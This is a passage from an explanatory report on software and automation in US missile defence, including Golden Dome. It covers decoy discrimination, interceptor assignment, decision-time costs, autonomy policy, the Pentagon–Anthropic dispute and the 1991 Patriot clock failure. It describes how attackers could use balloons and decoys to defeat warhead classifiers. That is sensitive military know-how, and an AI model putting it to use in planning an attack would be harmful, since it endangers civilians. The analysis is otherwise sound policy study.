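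In a hypothetical attack with 10 warheads and 90 decoys, a classifier keeps 95 per cent of the warheads on the target list and rejects 80 per cent of the decoys. On average, this leaves 9.5 warheads and 18 decoys, which reduces the number of targets from 100 to about 28. The American midcourse system had 44 interceptors when the physicists reported. That is far too few to fire one at each of the original 100 targets, but it would cover the remaining 28 and leave 16 interceptors unused.

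But the classifier also leaves an average of half a warhead per attack off the list, and the defence does not fire at objects that are not listed. If the classifier's errors are independent, the chance that all ten warheads are on the list is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. In about two such attacks out of five, the defence would therefore ignore at least one nuclear warhead, however good its interceptors were. Operators could set the classifier to keep more of the warheads, but if keeping 99 per cent of them meant also keeping half of the decoys, the list would grow to about 55 targets, more than the 44 interceptors could cover. The attacker can also make the list too long by adding decoys. With 900 decoys instead of 90, the classifier at its original setting would leave about 190 targets.

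The panel describes how an attacker could use aluminised plastic balloons to imitate a warhead's radar and infrared appearance, or instead vary the shapes, coatings and apparent temperatures of all the objects so that the warhead is just one odd object among many. The attacker can also put the warhead inside a balloon. North Korea has already shown that it can deliberately break up a rocket stage, which could produce debris with radar echoes like a warhead's.

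In principle, machine learning is well suited to this problem, because the best clue may be a combination of features that no engineer would think to specify. But training data are scarce. A company training a program to recognise cats has millions of labelled photographs, whereas the United States has held only about twenty intercept tests of its midcourse system since 1999, using targets and decoys that it made itself. Rivals keep their real decoys secret, and some of those decoys may never fly before a war. The panel thought that an attacker might need flight tests to be sure that lookalike decoys worked, but could probably use secret ground tests for balloons that hide a warhead.

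Even a perfect record over so few flights would prove little. A classifier that misses one warhead in seven has about a 5 per cent chance of making no errors in 20 flights. To rule out an error rate of 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need about 300 flights without an error.

Simulators can generate millions of examples, but a classifier trained on them learns only the differences between warheads and decoys that programmers built into the simulator. If a real balloon wobbles differently from a simulated one, the classifier may make the same high-confidence error about every warhead in the attack. Having independent teams invent countermeasures to test the system can partly address this problem. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, recommended this in 2010.

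The attacker also lacks data, because it can't test its decoys against the real American sensors. A decoy that fools a radar must also have the right temperature to fool an infrared telescope. Adding different kinds of sensor therefore probably helps the defence more than refining the classifier, because no software can recover a difference that the sensors didn't measure. Progress on sensors has been uneven. In its budget request for 2022, the Pentagon dropped a programme to examine objects in the threat cloud with lasers carried by drones.

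### Deciding which interceptor goes where

Weapon assignment starts from a list of targets and a limited stock of interceptors. In its standard form, the problem is to minimise the expected loss:

minimise Σⱼ *V*ⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)

Here *V*ⱼ is the value of whatever target *j* threatens, and *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that interceptor *i* would destroy target *j*. The product covers only the interceptors assigned to that target, so it is the probability that they all miss. Each interceptor can be assigned to at most one target.

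Suppose missile A threatens a city valued at 10 and missile B a base valued at 8. Interceptor 1 has an 80 per cent chance of destroying either missile. Interceptor 2 has a 70 per cent chance against A but only 10 per cent against B, because B is at the edge of its range. If both interceptors fire, there are four possible plans.

| Plan | Expected loss from A | Expected loss from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
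| Both at A | 10 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.6 | 8 | 8.6 |
| Both at B | 10 | 8 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.44 | 11.44 |
| 1 at A, 2 at B | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 8 × 0.9 = 7.2 | 9.2 |
| 1 at B, 2 at A | 10 × 0.3 = 3 | 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 | 4.6 |

The last plan has the lowest expected loss. Software that repeatedly picks the single most useful assignment would not find it. It would first send interceptor 1 to A, which cuts the expected loss by 8. Interceptor 2 can hardly reach B, so it would then do the most good by also going to A. The total expected loss would be 8.6, almost twice that of the last plan.

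A computer can check every possible plan for two interceptors, but this soon becomes impossible as the numbers grow. The 44 interceptors and 28 targets in the earlier example allow 28⁴⁴ plans, which is about 5 followed by 63 zeros. In 1986 Stuart Lloyd and Hans Witsenhausen proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case.

The shortcut gives the best answer when all the interceptors are equally effective against any given target. Optimisation software can also exactly solve many cases with dozens of interceptors in seconds. For larger cases, it can find a good plan and calculate how far that plan could be from the best one.

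Assigning interceptors is harder because the situation keeps changing. More missiles may be coming, so the defence has to weigh firing now against saving interceptors for later. Space-based interceptors make this choice harder, because each can reach a given missile only briefly. In *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) imagine hundreds of launches at once, with several orbiting interceptors able to reach each missile. The system would have seconds to decide which interceptors to assign to which missiles, and which missiles to leave for later layers of defence. Lasers need similar planning, because each can attack only one target at a time and has to stay on it for several seconds.

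Machine learning looks more promising for assigning interceptors than for discrimination. A program can learn by trial and error on millions of simulated attacks until it proposes good plans almost instantly. Mistakes are also easier to catch, because an ordinary computer can calculate the expected loss under any plan and compare it with the expected loss under a plan from a conventional method.

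This check covers only the arithmetic. People must decide beforehand how much a city counts compared with a missile field or a command post. The hit probabilities come from tests that may not resemble a real attack. The formula also assumes that misses are independent, but they would not be if the interceptors shared a design flaw or the defence had mistaken a decoy for the warhead.

### Steering, and checking for a hit

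The interceptor flies towards the target's predicted position and receives corrections from the ground on the way. Near the end, the kill vehicle separates and steers using its own infrared sensor. The classic guidance method, proportional navigation, uses a rule familiar to sailors, that two ships will collide if one stays on the same bearing from the other as they get closer. The guidance computer measures how fast the line to the target is turning and steers the vehicle to keep that line from turning.

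Early corrections need much less acceleration than late ones. If a kill vehicle is on course to miss by 100 metres with ten seconds left, a sideways acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, about a fifth of the Earth's gravity, would correct the error. With one second left, it would need a hundred times as much. Machine learning can add little to the steering itself, because the laws of motion are known and the existing methods work. It could help the kill vehicle choose among the objects in view, but this is the same discrimination problem as before, with the same lack of data and only seconds to decide.

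The defence could save many interceptors if it could reliably tell whether an interception had worked. Firing two at each of the 28 targets in the earlier example would take 56, which is more than the 44 available. With "shoot-look-shoot", the defence fires one interceptor at each target, looks at the result and fires again only if the target survived. If each interceptor works 80 per cent of the time, this takes about 34 interceptors on average and leaves 4 per cent of targets intact, the same as firing two at each. But if one miss in ten looks like a hit, 5.6 per cent survive. The first shot also has to come early enough to leave time for the second.

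The American midcourse system had never been tested this way when the panel reported. The Missile Defense Agency, which develops the system, had put an experimental set of 22 sensors on commercial satellites to watch for the flash of an impact. Each has only three single-pixel light detectors and can't track anything. The panel thought the sensors might distinguish a hit on a heavy warhead from a hit on a light balloon, but was less sure that they could distinguish a warhead from part of a rocket. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, noted that missile defence commanders didn't regard the system as proven. A machine-learning model might extract more information from the flashes, but there are only a handful of real interceptions to train it on.

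### Automatic systems without machine learning

Automation in missile defence is decades old, though debates about AI often treat it as new. The US Navy's Aegis system, which went to sea in 1983, can detect, select and fire at targets by itself. Its crew sets the conditions for firing in advance, such as a target's speed, height and direction, and chooses how much the system may do without further approval. In the most automatic mode, it fires at anything that meets the conditions unless someone stops it. The Army's Patriot system also has an automatic mode, intended mainly for ballistic missiles that leave the crew very little time to respond. Iron Dome selects its targets by predicting where each rocket will land, and an operator must normally approve the launch of an interceptor.

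All these functions can run on explicit rules and ordinary physics. Newer versions may include some learned components, which outsiders can't rule out because manufacturers don't publish their code, but the basic automation came first and works without them. Israel's civil defence command also uses explicit rules for public warnings. Gopalaswamy and Dant note that a radar detection can set off a warning within seconds with no human involved, because officials wrote the rules in advance and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches.

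How much a machine does without approval is therefore separate from how it reaches its conclusions. In its most automatic mode, Aegis can fire without approval and without any machine learning, while a neural network might only rank possible warheads for an officer to consider. With written rules, an investigator can usually find the rule that led to a launch and change it. A neural network's answer depends on millions of numbers set during training, so engineers may have trouble explaining a mistake or predicting the next one. Written rules do not guarantee safety either, since Patriot relied on them when it shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

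Replacing the rules in one step with a learned model can also affect the other steps. For example, a neural network might estimate the probability that an object is a warhead, while a conventional program still decides whether to fire by comparing that probability with a cut-off chosen years earlier for a different classifier. The decision would seem to come from a transparent rule, but it would depend on the network's estimate.

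### Golden Dome's command software

The first software job for Golden Dome is to make older systems share data. The American armed services built their radars, interceptors and control systems in separate programmes, and General Guetlein prioritised connecting what had been built "across all those stovepipes", according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome Czar Studying Architecture Options*. General Gregory Guillot, who commands US forces in North America, told Congress in March 2026 that the task was to tie "a dozen or more" command systems into one. Operators could then follow a missile from boost phase to terminal phase on a single screen.

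Guetlein calls the connecting software the "glue layer". In the second half of 2025 the programme brought together six companies to build it, each with its own contract, and later added Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and Raytheon. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Industry Consortium Conducts Live C2 Demonstration for Golden Dome*, the nine companies decide among themselves what to build and who should build it, and they brief Guetlein every week. They can vote to expel a member that falls behind, although Guetlein's chief engineer has the final say. The government owns the technical baseline, the agreed design that all the companies work to.

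The Pentagon has said little about the original six. An unnamed source told Reuters, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post, that Aalyria Technologies, Scale AI and Swoop Technologies were working on the project, as well as Anduril and Palantir. Fortune (2026) reported in a headline that SpaceX had joined an industry group developing Golden Dome software.

The companies held a live demonstration early in 2026. Guetlein said in March that it had shown the new network to be "comparable" to existing Army and Missile Defense Agency systems, but gave no details. Two larger tests followed, one in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, Guetlein's deputy at the time, said they were meant to validate the software and new links between sensors and weapons, over the largest areas the programme had yet used. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused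 on C2, software* (2026) gives no figures for the software's speed or accuracy. The tests are evidence that the programme can connect equipment in new ways, but not of how well it would perform against a large attack with many decoys.

The next deadline is the summer of 2027, when the programme aims to start connecting interceptors to the network. Guetlein set out this plan in January 2026, as reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors*. Gibson wanted bigger and more complex tests before then, but they depend on 2027 funding that Congress has yet to settle.

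Space-based interceptors need their own software to control the armed satellites. On 30 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had dropped SpaceX, Turion Space and General Dynamics Mission Systems from the group developing it. The companies had not done well enough at the first milestone, which tested early software and propulsion, according to trend's *SpaceX scheidet bei Software-Auftrag für Raketenabwehr aus* (2026), an Austrian account of the report. All twelve interceptor contractors had passed their ground tests by August, so passing those tests was apparently not enough to stay in the competition.

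SpaceX is still competing to build interceptor hardware. Kommersant's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian summary of the same report, says the company is also still working on two military satellite networks and on software for the wider shield. In July, Airforce Technology's *Sensor to shooter* (2026) had described the company as building nearly every layer of the system. The article also discusses plans for data centres in orbit, which could process sensor data without first sending it to the ground.

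Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior officers see a key role for AI in the system's command and control. The Army has also discussed with Anduril using more AI in fire control. Anduril bought Numerica, which wrote fire-control software for the Army's air and missile defence network. In September Guetlein said that people could approve everything in peacetime, and that automation could increase as a threat accelerated. None of these statements identifies which steps would use learned models or what data would train them.

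Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support Golden Dome, think the programme is neglecting decision-making. They searched its awards for rules connecting sensors to weapons, a model to rehearse those rules and a test to prove them, and found none. In their words, the government "has not yet bought the decision". They want the government to define this decision layer openly and have a contractor with no hardware of its own to favour integrate it.

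Their search is weaker evidence than it sounds, because much of the relevant work is secret. The nine companies may already be writing such rules, and the 2026 tests examined links between sensors and weapons. Guetlein has said that hackers began attacking defence contractors two days after the Senate confirmed him in July 2025, and that Pentagon leaders then told the programme to "go silent". The programme has not published the system's design, and Guetlein has declined to say what the command software costs. Secrecy may well protect the software from attack, but it prevents outside engineers from checking whether the decision rules exist and how well they work.

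## How much time there is to decide, and who decides to fire

Firing rules matter most when nobody has time to question them, and the time available varies greatly between phases of a missile's flight. A crew facing a warhead in midcourse may have several minutes to think. A space-based interceptor aimed at a missile whose engines are still burning must be launched almost immediately, and people can help make that decision only if the defence buys many more interceptors.

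### From launch to the last useful hit

The American Physical Society panel calculated the time available to intercept two North Korean missiles. For the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15, satellites would confirm the launch after about 45 seconds. Computers would need another 20 seconds to estimate the missile's path and produce a firing solution, which specifies when and where to send an interceptor to hit it. The interceptor would have to hit within 285 seconds of launch, because soon after that the warhead would be fast enough to reach the United States. An interceptor fired at 65 seconds would therefore have at most 220 seconds to reach the missile.

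The solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 burns out much sooner, which leaves an interceptor only 120 seconds.

| Seconds after launch | Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect the launch | 45 | 30 |
| Firing solution ready | 65 | 45 |
| Last useful hit, excluding northern cities and Alaska | 285 | 165 |
| Last useful hit, including northern cities | 275 | 155 |
| Last useful hit, including Alaska | 260 | 145 |

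The deadline is earliest for Alaska because a missile needs less speed to reach it. Defenders don't know the target when they have to fire, and a missile can start out towards the East Coast and then veer towards Alaska. A defence meant to cover all 50 states would therefore have to meet the Alaskan deadline every time.

None of these figures includes decision time, the panel's term for extra seconds between the first estimate of the missile's path and the order to fire. People or software could use those seconds to check whether the object is an ICBM, some other missile or a deliberate fake, and whether the defence's equipment is working. Without them, interceptors leave "almost automatically", in the panel's words. The panel cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies, which found it counterproductive to commit an interceptor before these times.

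Many North Korean missiles would be hundreds of kilometres inside Chinese airspace, or above it, when intercepted. The defender would have to fire several interceptors over China, perhaps dozens, and any that missed would come down in China or Russia. A hit could also stop the missile's engine without destroying the warhead, which might then fall on China, Russia, Canada or a part of the United States nearer the launch site. Automating the decision to fire therefore means deciding in advance how much risk to impose on other countries.

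Attackers could also exploit a defence that fires without pausing. One countermeasure on the panel's list is to launch decoy rockets at the same time as the real missile. A system with no time to tell them apart would have to fire at all of them or risk ignoring the real missile.

Better software might create some decision time. The panel thought that improved sensors and machine learning could speed up both estimating the target's path and deciding to fire, but said that nobody had yet quantified the gain. If software cut the 20 seconds of tracking to 10, an officer could have the other 10 to decide without any loss of reach. The programme could instead use those seconds to manage with fewer interceptors, and would have good reason to if it were short of money.

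### The price of a thirty-second pause

A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about an hour and a half while the Earth turns underneath it, so it is out of range of North Korea nearly all the time. Because the attacker chooses when to launch, the defence needs enough satellites to keep at least one in range at all times.

The panel assumed interceptors that accelerate at ten times the Earth's gravity, on average, to 4 kilometres a second. They take about 41 seconds to reach that speed, which costs them as much distance as a delay of about 20 seconds would. An interceptor's reach *r*, in kilometres, after a flight of *t* seconds is therefore roughly:

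*r* = 4 × (*t* − 20)

For a flight of 220 seconds, this gives 800 kilometres. The panel's round figure is about 1,000, but the simpler formula reproduces the proportions in its results quite well. A circle with a radius of 800 kilometres covers about 2 million square kilometres. The panel's satellites would pass over everything between 45 degrees north and 45 degrees south, an area of about 360 million square kilometres, so covering it would take 180 satellites even with no overlap. Real satellites on crossing orbits bunch together in some places and leave gaps in others. The panel's minimum for a single Hwasong-15 is 400 satellites.

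Four hundred interceptors are enough to defend against one missile at a time. New satellites move into position after about 200 seconds, so a second missile launched later than that would meet fresh interceptors. An attacker would do better to launch all its missiles at once, because the defence would then need another 400 interceptors for each extra missile.

A pause before firing shrinks the circle each interceptor can cover. An interceptor that travels at 4 kilometres a second loses 120 kilometres of reach in a 30-second pause, which cuts its reach against a Hwasong-15 from 800 kilometres to 680. The area it covers is proportional to the square of its reach, so the defence needs (800/680)², or about 1.4 times as many interceptors. Against a Hwasong-18, the same pause cuts the reach from 400 kilometres to 280 and roughly doubles the number of interceptors needed. The panel's estimates are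 below.

| Missiles launched together | Interceptors with no decision time | Interceptors with 30 seconds | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 | 25% |
| 4 Hwasong-15s | 1,600 | 2,200 | 38% |
| 10 Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 | 38% |
| 1 Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 | 125% |
| 10 Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 | 125% |

Most of the assumptions behind these numbers favour the defence, including that every interceptor works, that the attacker uses no countermeasures, and that the defence does not protect Alaska or the northern parts of the Midwest and both coasts. By the simple formula, covering the northern cities would take about 10 per cent more interceptors against the Hwasong-15 and nearly 25 per cent more against the Hwasong-18. Adding Alaska would bring the increases to about 30 and 55 per cent. If each interceptor worked only four times in five, a cautious planner would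 want two for every missile, doubling the number of interceptors needed.

The panel assumed that the satellites would be spread fairly evenly. Using orbits that concentrate them at the latitudes where interceptions would happen might cut the number needed by as much as half, although missiles aimed at different parts of the United States would pass through quite a wide range of latitudes.

The panel's prices imply roughly $19 million to $32 million for each interceptor in orbit. At that price, thirty seconds of decision time against ten Hwasong-15s would cost an extra $29 billion to $49 billion, or about $1 billion to $1.6 billion a second. Cheaper launches and mass production could reduce these costs by a factor of ten or more. The panel doubted that a military programme would achieve all of those savings, because commercial operators often accept lower reliability to cut costs.

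Interceptors on ships or drones can stay near North Korea, but a pause before firing shortens their reach too. The panel considered interceptors that fly at 5 kilometres a second. If North Korean air defences reached only 100 kilometres out to sea, such interceptors, fired at once from a strip of water off North Korea's east coast, could stop a Hwasong-15 bound for Boston. A pause of 30 seconds would shorten their reach by about 120 kilometres. Against the Hwasong-18, it would shorten their reach by about 135 kilometres and leave no safe position from which they could protect even the West Coast. A Hwasong-15 aimed at Los Angeles would leave the defence some time to decide, but North Korea has no reason to choose a path that gives the defence that time.

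In principle, the defence could partly get round this problem by firing immediately and letting an officer call the interceptor off during its flight, since a kill vehicle that can steer into a missile can also steer past it. Against a Hwasong-15, the officer might then have two or three minutes to decide instead of none. But every false alarm would use up interceptors and open a gap in the constellation. Chinese and Russian sensors might also detect the interceptors leaving, and nobody watching would know that an officer was about to call them off.

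### More time in midcourse

A thirty-second pause takes up about 2 per cent of a 25-minute midcourse phase, compared with a quarter of the 120 seconds available against a Hwasong-18.

The crew has less than the full 25 minutes to decide, because the interceptor needs time to reach the warhead. If that takes eight minutes, a crew planning a single shot has up to 17 minutes for tracking, discrimination and the decision to fire. If the crew plans to fire, spend two minutes checking the result and fire again, it has to launch the first interceptor within seven minutes. Seven minutes is still enough for officers to talk to one another and ask for another radar reading.

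A large number of targets also reduces the time available to judge each one. With 100 objects in a threat cloud, seven minutes allows about four seconds per object, too little for a person to judge them sensibly one by one. Software would have to sort the objects and propose a firing plan. An officer could still approve the plan as a whole, which is weaker control than approving each shot but much stronger than none.

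In the terminal phase, time is short again, which is largely why Patriot and Aegis have automatic modes.

The United States has not yet had to settle the hardest case, boost-phase interception, for its own territory. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026), Marc Berkowitz, the assistant secretary of defence for space policy, described the present national defence as ground-based and single-layered. That layer intercepts missiles in midcourse, which allows the most time to decide. Space-based interceptors would introduce the boost-phase problem in some engagements, but the Space Force also wants them to hit missiles in midcourse and hypersonic weapons as they glide, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*. The same satellite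 might have to fire at one target within seconds but have minutes to decide on another.

Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon research official, argues that Golden Dome's command and control must be fully autonomous to cope with massed missile attacks and salvos of hypersonic weapons (Sherman 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). The panel's figures support her argument for the boost phase, unless Congress is willing to pay for far more interceptors. They give much less support for removing people from midcourse defence against a few North Korean warheads, which the existing system was built to provide.

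### Who turns the dial

People discussing automated weapons usually distinguish between a human in the loop, who must approve each engagement, and a human on the loop, who can stop the machine but doesn't have to approve its actions. General Guetlein wants Golden Dome to be able to move between these arrangements and beyond them.

At the Senate hearing in April 2026, Guetlein spoke of automating the system and using AI to get "a better fire control solution" from more data. In August he told an audience in Alabama that AI was mainly for combining data from many kinds of sensor, but that it would also be needed to choose the best weapon for each threat and assess the damage. He said operators would select the amount of automation, "from none to fully automated". On 14 September he said that the system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as a threat accelerated.

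Gopalaswamy and Dant, who quote the September remarks, accept that no chain of command could handle thousands of tracks in the time available. They object that Guetlein described a slider without saying who moves it. Somebody has to decide whether the threat has accelerated, which engagements the machine may then handle by itself, and what it should do about a track that could be a launch or a cloud of debris. An enemy who learned which conditions move the slider could try to create them.

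The August remarks give the choice to operators, but an operator could be anyone from a junior officer at a console to the general in charge of defending North America. Guetlein has not publicly said which, though he may have settled the question in secret. The answer matters because a junior officer might see an attack first but know the least about the wider crisis.

Slow human decisions can also do harm. Gopalaswamy and Dant recall that drones flew over Langley air base in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights in December 2023. Personnel at the base detected them, but nobody there could establish their purpose or had the authority to act. In January 2024 an attack drone reached Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, just as a friendly drone was returning. The defenders fired no interceptor, and three soldiers died. At Langley, at least, the problem was a lack of authority rather than time,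 and faster computers alone would not have solved it.

The programme's first stage gives priority to stopping a surprise attack on national leaders. Such an attack would come while the system was still on its peacetime setting, which requires people to approve each shot. Leaving the system on automatic all the time would avoid the delay for approval, but would also put every satellite launch and missile test at risk of mistaken interception.

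Buyers of a boost-phase defence will have made much of the choice between firing at once and waiting for human approval years before any launch. By the panel's figures, a constellation of 1,600 interceptors could take on four Hwasong-15s if it fired at once, but only about three if it waited 30 seconds. A constellation of 16,000 could take on ten Hwasong-18s if it fired at once, but only four if it paused first. An operator who allowed more time for human approval would give up much of the protection that Congress had paid for, and would be under strong pressure to reverse that decision.

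### What the Pentagon's rules require

The Pentagon's general policy on weapons that can fire by themselves is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then the deputy defence secretary, issued it in November 2012, and the Department of Defense most recently updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The updated version, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

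The directive requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the circumstances. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces receive them, but the deputy secretary can waive these reviews if the military need is urgent.

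Supervised autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior reviews if they engage objects, not people, in local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack sends more missiles at once than a defence can comfortably handle. The weapon must also be protecting either a fixed installation with people in it or the crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle that carries it.

A Patriot battery beside an air base and Aegis on a destroyer both fit this description. A space-based interceptor does not fit it well, because defending a continent is not really local defence and the satellite has no crew. A constellation that could fire automatically would therefore probably need senior approval under the 2023 wording. The officials could give that approval, so the directive mainly requires named people to take responsibility for automation rather than preventing it.

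In National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed on 5 June 2026, President Trump told the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS. The deadline fell in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a version newer than the 2023 one.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask what would limit the risks if a revision sped up deployment, shortened testing or reduced the scope for human judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that weaker safeguards could lead to "friendly fire and civilian harm". Supporters of a revision can fairly reply that AI has changed a lot since January 2023. An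 annual review would at least keep the policy from falling that far behind again.

The CSIS paper argues that the software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. That change would matter for Golden Dome. At present it is easier to think of the interceptor as the weapon and the network as supporting infrastructure, but if nine companies build a network that chooses targets for everybody's interceptors, separate reviews of each interceptor could miss the part that makes the decision. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours a narrower revision with tighter definitions, and points out that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous systems. Golden Dome could be any of the three at different times, because its level of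 autonomy is adjustable.

A well-worded policy does not help if the people running programmes don't follow it. In October 2026 a congressional watchdog found that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons projects, did not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines, according to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Those guidelines are separate from Directive 3000.09 and the finding is not about Golden Dome, but it is still a reason to ask for evidence that reviews take place.

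### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Companies that supply AI can set their own limits on its use, and in the winter of 2025–26 missile defence became part of a bitter argument about whether they should. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was one of the few companies whose AI the Pentagon could use on classified networks. Its terms prohibited using its AI for surveillance of US citizens or in autonomous weapons.

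In early December 2025 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's rule on autonomous weapons would lead it to refuse help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports incompatible accounts of the answer. People familiar with the administration said Amodei had replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. People familiar with the company's view said it had offered an exception for missile defence. An Anthropic spokesman called the first account "patently false" and said that every version of the contract language the company proposed would have allowed missile defence.

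No public record settles what Amodei said in December. On 24 February 2026, in a meeting with Hegseth, he repeated that the Pentagon could use Claude to automate missile defence. By then, at least, the two sides agreed on the case that had caused the row, but they still disagreed about who should define the exceptions. The Pentagon wanted the right to "all lawful uses" and said it could not run military operations around a supplier's list of exclusions. Anthropic wanted to keep its two restrictions.

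The panel's timeline partly supports the Pentagon's general point. There is no time to ask a supplier for permission in the 120 seconds an interceptor has to reach a Hwasong-18, so any limits have to be clear before the attack begins. But a written exception for missile defence or a law would make them clear. Albergotti also cites an argument from the legal publication *Lawfare* that Congress should set these terms, instead of leaving them to "bilateral haggling between a defense secretary and a startup CEO".

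At the February meeting the Pentagon gave Anthropic until that Friday to accept. A senior official said that if the company did not, Hegseth would use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to force it to comply, and would label it a "supply chain risk". Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. The company sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

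It is unclear what Claude would have done in a missile defence system. A large language model is an unlikely choice for steering an interceptor, which conventional guidance software already does well. It could help write software, summarise intelligence or plan exercises, but these tasks would not usually make it part of an autonomous weapon.

### Firing an interceptor and launching a nuclear weapon

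Automating missile defence is a separate decision from giving a computer control of nuclear weapons, though people sometimes discuss them as if they were the same. Current American interceptors against long-range missiles carry no nuclear warhead. But the Sprint and Spartan interceptors that the United States deployed in the mid-1970s did, so firing one would have been a use of nuclear weapons.

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing and carrying out that decision. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. No comparable promise covers interceptors. Gopalaswamy and Dant note that nuclear command has dealt with questions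 of authority through doctrine and law for 70 years, and they want similar discipline for Golden Dome's orbiting interceptors.

The strongest argument for automating interception is that an interceptor launched 30 seconds late may miss its only chance. This argument does not apply to retaliation, because a country with a second-strike capability can wait to see whether warheads land and, if they do, still retaliate from its submarines. Mistakes in retaliation are also far more dangerous. An interceptor fired in error might destroy a satellite launcher and cause a serious diplomatic crisis, whereas a nuclear missile fired in error could kill a million people and start a war that killed many more.

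The two decisions can still affect each other, because infrared satellites and radars supply data for both. If a false alarm set off an automatic defence, the president would hear within a minute or two that sensors had detected an attack and that interceptors were already on their way. The second report might seem to confirm the first, although both would come from the same mistaken reading.

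## How automated warning and defence systems make mistakes

Faults in automated warning and defence systems have killed soldiers and airmen and have sent American nuclear bomber crews to their aircraft at least three times. The causes in the best-documented cases were faulty arithmetic, overly broad rules, broken equipment, and crews who trusted their screens. None of these cases involved machine learning, but a system that uses it could fail in all the same ways and in some new ones.

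### A rounding error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery was protecting the air base there, but it never fired. The GAO, which audits for Congress, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time (*Patriot Missile Defense*, 1992).

When a Patriot radar detects something that might be a Scud, the computer uses the missile's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where a Scud would be a moment later. It then processes only the echoes from a small region around that point, called the range gate. An object inside the gate counts as a confirmed target.

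The computer's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment it started, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, just as one third does in decimals. The computer had room for only 24 bits, so it dropped the rest and used a number that was too small by about 0.000000095. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths of a second, and the error had grown to:

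3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

At about 2,000 metres a second, the speed implied by the auditors' figures, a missile travels almost 700 metres in that time.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the radar's range gate had moved so far that a Scud would fall outside it, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

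A slow clock alone would have been nearly harmless, because a computer needs only the interval between two moments to predict a missile's movement. If both readings are wrong by the same amount, subtracting one from the other removes the error. The numerical analyst Robert Skeel explained in *SIAM News* in 1992 that the error became dangerous because programmers had put a more accurate time conversion into only some parts of the software, so the computer was comparing an accurate time with an inaccurate one.

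Patriot's designers had expected it to fight Soviet aircraft in Europe and to move every few hours. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed put and ran for days. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, but the crews didn't know they needed to do it. On 11 February the Army received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. It released corrected software five days later. Officials assumed that nobody else ran a battery for that long, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

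With a correct clock, the battery might have hit the Scud. The Army might also have found the fault sooner if American commanders had used data recorders, as the Israelis did. The American commanders had refused because they feared the recorders would shut the system down.

### Mistaking friendly aircraft for missiles

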